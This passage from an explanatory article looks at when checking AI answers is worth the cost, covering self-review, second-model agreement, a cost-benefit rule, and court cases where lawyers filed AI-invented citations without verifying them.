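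Users can also have the model check an answer in a fresh session, where it doesn't see the conversation that produced the answer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code and compared several ways of having a model find them. On F1, a combined measure of missed errors and false flags, a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session could easily be chance. All of these scores are low, so when a model finds no errors in a document, that is weak evidence that there are none.

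### Asking a second model

A user who gets conflicting answers from two models knows that at least one of them is wrong. She learns less when they agree, because, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, both may have made the same mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

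Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They will agree on about 86 questions, and about 2 of those shared answers will be wrong. If a user looks up the other 14 answers herself, she cuts her errors from 10 to about 2. She can't tell which of the shared answers are wrong, and asking the two models again won't reveal them.

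*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer share more errors, so a model from another company is the better choice for checking answers, all else being equal. The checking model should also be accurate, since accuracy mattered more than model family in tests by Gorbett and colleagues.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule covers all of these practices. A check pays if

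C < p × H × d

where C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, H is the harm a wrong answer would do, and d is the share of errors that the check finds. (For a check that can spoil right answers, such as a model's own review, the expected damage belongs on the left-hand side.) The figures in the next two examples are invented, except for the fine.

For example, a chatbot might recommend a restaurant that has a 5% chance of being closed that evening. A wasted trip would cost the user £10 in time and fares, and phoning the restaurant would catch 90% of such errors, so the call is worth 0.05 × £10 × 0.9, or 45p. If it takes two minutes and she values her time at £15 an hour, it costs her 50p, so she may as well go without calling. If she is taking eight people to a birthday dinner an hour away, a wasted trip might cost £200, and the same call would be worth £9.

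If each of the 20 citations in a court filing has a 2% chance of being invented or seriously misdescribed, the chance that at least one is bad is 33%. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each case needs $1,500 of time to read them all. Suppose reading them would catch 95% of bad filings.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what counts as harm. Where US courts have ordered a payment in such cases involving lawyers, the median amount is $3,000, according to a count by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. If H is $3,000, the check is worth only about $950, and a lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip it. The check becomes worthwhile once the harm exceeds about $4,800. A lost case, a departing client or a suspension could easily cost more than that.

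The lawyer is also fined only if somebody notices the error. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's answering brief didn't mention the two invented cases in the opposing brief. Much of the harm falls on the client and the court rather than on the lawyer, so courts have good reason not to let lawyers decide for themselves whether to check.

Looking up whether the 20 cases exist might take 20 minutes, at a cost of $100. Counting only the median fine, this would pay for itself if it caught just over a tenth of the bad filings. It would miss real cases that are misdescribed, so it can't replace reading the cases.

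### Why some claims are cheap to check

Many useful answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by dividing by one prime number after another takes 24 attempts, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. A user can confirm a suggested crossword answer from the clue and the crossing letters, or a cheap flight from the airline's own page. A proof checker can confirm a proof that took a great deal of computing to find.

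A summary is much harder to check. Someone has to read all of a 300-page report to be sure that a two-page summary leaves out nothing important, and by then they could have written the summary themselves. Claims that something doesn't exist are hard to check for the same reason. One decision is enough to show that a court has ruled a certain way, but showing that no court has ruled otherwise means repeating the whole search.

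Users can catch some errors quickly even when a full check would take a long time. A lawyer in New Mexico gave ChatGPT a transcript and other material from a murder trial and expected, as he told the court, "a bulletproof summary". Reuters' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (2026) reports that his brief contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. The state's highest court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt. A full check would have meant reading the transcript, the work he had given to ChatGPT, but he could have searched it for each witness's name in minutes.

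### How often people check

Most people don't open the sources cited in an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from March 2025, from people who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary with links to its sources. Users clicked on one of those links in 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often, on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of those without. The overviews may not have caused these differences, because people may be asking simpler questions when an overview appears.

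The figures for chatbots are higher but still low. In a user study described in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's references got the most attention. People clicked on them about 12% of the time and hovered over them, which can bring up a short preview, about 22% of the time. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate, such as Alibaba's Qwen. They seem to have judged the answers by how plausible they sounded, which is a poor test of a language model.

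By the cost rule, not clicking is often sensible. For example, someone making breakfast doesn't need a second source for the boiling point of egg white. The figures would be more worrying for medical or legal questions, but neither study reports clicks separately for those. Participants in such studies are also unusual. Most people who began the survey for *The Decision to Verify* (2026) quit after the introduction because they would have had to install a browser extension.

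Professionals under time pressure skip checks too. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had growing reasons to distrust the citations in papers, but they overlooked many for lack of time or expertise. They were reluctant to leave the checking to AI because they didn't know how reliable its judgments were. One of their suggestions was to focus on the citations that matter most to a paper's argument.

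Users find it harder to keep checking a model's answers when the model is usually right. If 1% of its answers are wrong, a user who carefully checks 50 of them has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. She may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. She'd be right about easy questions, but checking 50 easy answers teaches her very little about whether the model will be right when she asks an obscure question.

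### Do warnings help?

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that lawyers still file AI-generated errors despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Even a warning about a specific draft can fail. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven invented or misrepresented quotes, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

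Cases like his can't show how well warnings work overall, because lawyers who heed a warning never appear in the record. Experiments could, if they measure whether people check answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. One experiment it reviews tested a general disclaimer by asking people what they believed and would share. A disclaimer could do well on that measure without prompting anyone to check anything.

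*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the way a chatbot presents its sources affects whether people verify them, but that the best design remains unclear. Much of that work used general-knowledge questions instead of the personal queries that people bring to chatbots. Displaying a confidence score creates another problem, because a high score on a wrong answer will discourage users from making the check that could have caught the error.

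### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide the best public record of failed checking, because the other side has a reason to look for errors and judges publish their findings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

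News reports sometimes get these numbers wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 1,598 US cases by June 2026, but that appears to be the worldwide total. AFP's figures for the same month are 1,600 cases in 35 countries, including 1,116 in the United States.

Not every case led to a lawyer being punished. As of October, 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the lawyers' entries. But the yearly number of US entries involving lawyers has risen fast, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

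Lawyers had signed many of these filings, which is supposed to certify that they have reviewed the contents. In *LNU v. Blanche*, unlicensed law graduates had written the briefs, and the firm had forbidden them to use AI. The lawyer who signed admitted that he and his colleague didn't normally vet the citations. When the lawyers noticed the two invented cases, the lawyers called them typographical errors and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the claims. The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had repeatedly misled it.

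Having more lawyers sign a filing doesn't guarantee that any of them has read the cases it cites. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had all signed filings with fabricated or misrepresented legal authority.

A recent Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, is the most discouraging because the firm had done much of what an adviser would recommend. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and that more than 200 employees had taken its training on AI ethics. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, but he left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying them.

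After the other side objected, the lawyer filed a corrected version. The judge noted in her order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), that this version removed the quotation marks from invented statements of law but kept the statements. She ruled that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, let alone to a program. In November 2026 she ordered him to pay $2,500 himself, but didn't order his firm to pay.

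People would find it harder to sign off without checking if they had to write down, for every citation, the passage that supports the claim. This would take nearly as long as reading the cases, but by signing, they already promise that they have read them.

The problem also occurs outside law. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 it had charged the government for a review. According to Voss, the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quote.

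None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people prepared with AI and filed without trouble. The number of cases can rise because more lawyers use chatbots, or because judges and opponents have learned to look for errors, even while each filing becomes less likely to contain one.

Calculating how often AI-written court filings contain citation errors requires knowing how many such filings there are, and estimates of that number are rough. *Pro Se Automation* ran a detector of AI-written text on 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts between 2019 and 2026, and the share flagged rose from almost nothing to more than 18%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark cited for the detector's accuracy included no legal text and that such tools often flag human writing. Even with a perfect detector, someone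 would still have to check the citations in a random sample of the flagged filings, including those that no judge or opponent had questioned.
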